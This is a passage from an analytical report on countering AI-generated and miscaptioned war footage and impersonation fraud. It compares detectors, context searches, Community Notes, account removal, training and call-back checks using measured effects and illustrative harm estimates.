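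*X розправляється з творцями, що крадуть контент* (Syzov, 2026) reports that X also began sending the earnings from copied posts to the first uploader in July. This could reduce the profit from old footage, which the March rule did not cover. But it might also encourage some creators to generate new clips, which have no earlier uploader to claim the money. The two rules could therefore push deceivers in opposite directions, though we don't have data on whether either did.

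Removing accounts reduces reach whatever media they post. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake War Videos Spread via Hacked Accounts on X* (2026) reports that X acted against a user in Pakistan who had hacked 31 accounts to spread AI-generated war videos. In April, X's head of product said the platform was suspending 208 bots a minute (about 300,000 a day), according to Syzov. These counts don't measure how many fewer people see false claims. Because new accounts are cheap, removal hurts a campaign most when the account's following took years to build.

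### Warnings, training and call-back checks

Advance warnings and media training try to make an audience harder to fool. Before an expected attack, the government could warn residents that people will share old clips of collapsing bridges. Such a warning works on any kind of media, but someone has to predict the story. Training is more general. *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran* (Tuquero, 2025) gave readers advice on telling real footage from fake after a wave of AI-generated, out-of-context and video-game images.

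Teaching people to check sources should stay useful longer than teaching them to spot AI flaws, because those flaws disappear as generators improve. In Pavão's test, practice barely helped people recognise Midjourney pictures. Training can also make people too suspicious, so a good evaluation would measure whether they still believe authentic footage. Recognising a trick in a quiz straight after a lesson is much easier than noticing it in a busy feed weeks later, and we lack a good estimate of how much warnings or training reduce the number of people a real campaign deceives.

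A call-back check is a rule against acting on an unexpected request until you have contacted the person through a number you already had. Under this rule, a familiar face or voice is not enough to get a request approved, however good the fake is, and the rule works equally well against a forged email. A call-back check could stop most kinds of false payment request, but even a perfect detector of AI-made media could not stop most business email compromise, which seems to need no AI.

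It is harder to say how often the check works in practice, because loss figures leave out the payments that a phone call prevented. People skip checks when a caller sounds frightened or a supposed boss demands secrecy, and a check can fail if a fraudster has taken over the real person's phone. A company can reduce skipped checks by making its payment system refuse large transfers until a second employee has confirmed them.

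| Measure | What it acts on | Works on authentic footage? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-media detector | Supporting media | No | Four systems caught 39–62% of AI images from late 2025 |
| Search for earlier copies | False context | Yes, if a copy is online | Found pages for 89% of miscaptioned posts |
| Community Notes | Reach and belief | Yes | 5.5% fewer views and 11.6% fewer reposts over a post's life |
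| Warnings and training | The audience | Yes | No good estimate for real campaigns |
| Account removal | Reach | Yes | Counts of accounts, but not of people spared |
| X's March 2026 penalty | Money | No | Fakes kept spreading, with no count from before and after |
| Call-back checks | Credibility | Yes | No good estimate of losses prevented |

### Two kinds of harm, two rankings

The effects in the table are in different units, so we can't rank the measures by comparing them directly. We can compare measures by roughly estimating how much harm each one prevents:

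harm prevented = share of harm it can touch × how often it works × share that deceivers can't regain by switching method

The last factor matters because a blocked deceiver may switch to another method. If a detector blocks a generated clip of the bridge and the campaign posts the flood clip instead, to the same effect, the detector has not prevented the deception.

All the inputs in the following example are illustrative. In public political misinformation, miscaptioned media causes 65% of the harm, synthetic media 15%, and edited media the rest. In impersonation fraud, cloned voices and faces cause 60% of the harm, miscaptioned media 5%, and emails and human impersonators the rest. This fraud category is much narrower than the fraud reported to the FBI, most of which doesn't seem to involve AI. Both tools work half the time on the media they apply to, which is a generous assumption given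 how late corrections arrive.

| Harm and tool | Can touch | Works | Not regained | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political misinformation, detector | 15% | 50% | 30% | about 2% |
| Political misinformation, context tool | 65% | 50% | 50% | about 16% |
| Impersonation fraud, detector | 60% | 50% | 70% | 21% |
| Impersonation fraud, context tool | 5% | 50% | 50% | about 1% |

The context tool prevents about seven times as much political harm as the detector, but the detector prevents about 17 times as much fraud. The detector does badly in politics partly because old footage is a good substitute for synthetic media. A fraudster who can't use a cloned voice has fewer alternatives.

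The detector would match the context tool in the political case only if synthetic media caused 50% of the harm and miscaptioned media 30%. A much cheaper detector could be better value even if synthetic media caused a smaller share of the harm. With the original shares, it would have to cost less than a seventh as much as the context tool.

The detector's lead in fraud doesn't make it the best choice there. Suppose a call-back check could apply to 90% of the harm, people use it half the time, and fraudsters regain a fifth of what they lose. It would then prevent 36% of the harm, compared with 21% for the detector. It also needs no updating when generators improve. Detection would be more useful where calling back is impractical, such as when a phone company screens millions of calls.

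### The case for funding detection anyway

The measures also depend on one another. Contributors to Community Notes often cite AI assistants as evidence that a picture is synthetic. Chrysidis and colleagues found that Grok, X's own chatbot, accounted for 47% of the mentions of specific AI systems in notes about images. Yet AFP reported that Grok wrongly labelled many AI-generated pictures of the war in Iran as real. Besides catching fakes directly, better detectors would therefore improve Community Notes and any penalty that relies on those notes.

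Courts and newsrooms also face cases where a context search can't help. If somebody produces a secret recording of the transport minister taking a bribe, there may be no earlier copy to find, and a judge or editor still has to decide whether it is genuine. The Kerch Strait bridge really was attacked and only the footage was fake, so confirming the attack would not have exposed the clip. Judges and editors also check few items and can weigh a detector's result against other evidence, so false alarms do less damage than on a platform.

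The best argument for spending on detection now is that good detection takes years to build. Researchers need samples from many generators, tests on real posts and experienced staff, and they can't assemble these in the week a convincing fake appears. The synthetic share may also keep rising, and the harm could increase suddenly once viewers stop noticing flaws. Detection can therefore be worth funding as insurance even if it prevents little harm today.

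Detectors quickly become less effective. RINE's detection rate almost halved between early 2023 and late 2025, falling about 23% a year, while Gemma 3's fell about 10% a year. CONVEX also contains more AI images from 2025 than from 2023. If we apply RINE's early-2023 rate to the 2023 images and its late-2025 rate to the 2025 images, the number it catches almost doubles, from about 1,140 to 2,170, but the number it misses rises almost ninefold, from about 390 to 3,350.

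The falling detection rate also weakens the argument that detection will become more valuable as the synthetic share rises. If the detector in the political example worked only 30% of the time, synthetic media would have to cause about 59% of the harm, rather than 50%, for the detector to match the context tool.

Chrysidis and colleagues measured this decline in detectors that were not retrained. They recommend retraining detectors repeatedly, which makes detection a continuing expense. The insurance argument therefore supports paying for a steady supply of new samples and for people who can retrain detectors quickly, more than it supports buying a finished detector to scan every post.
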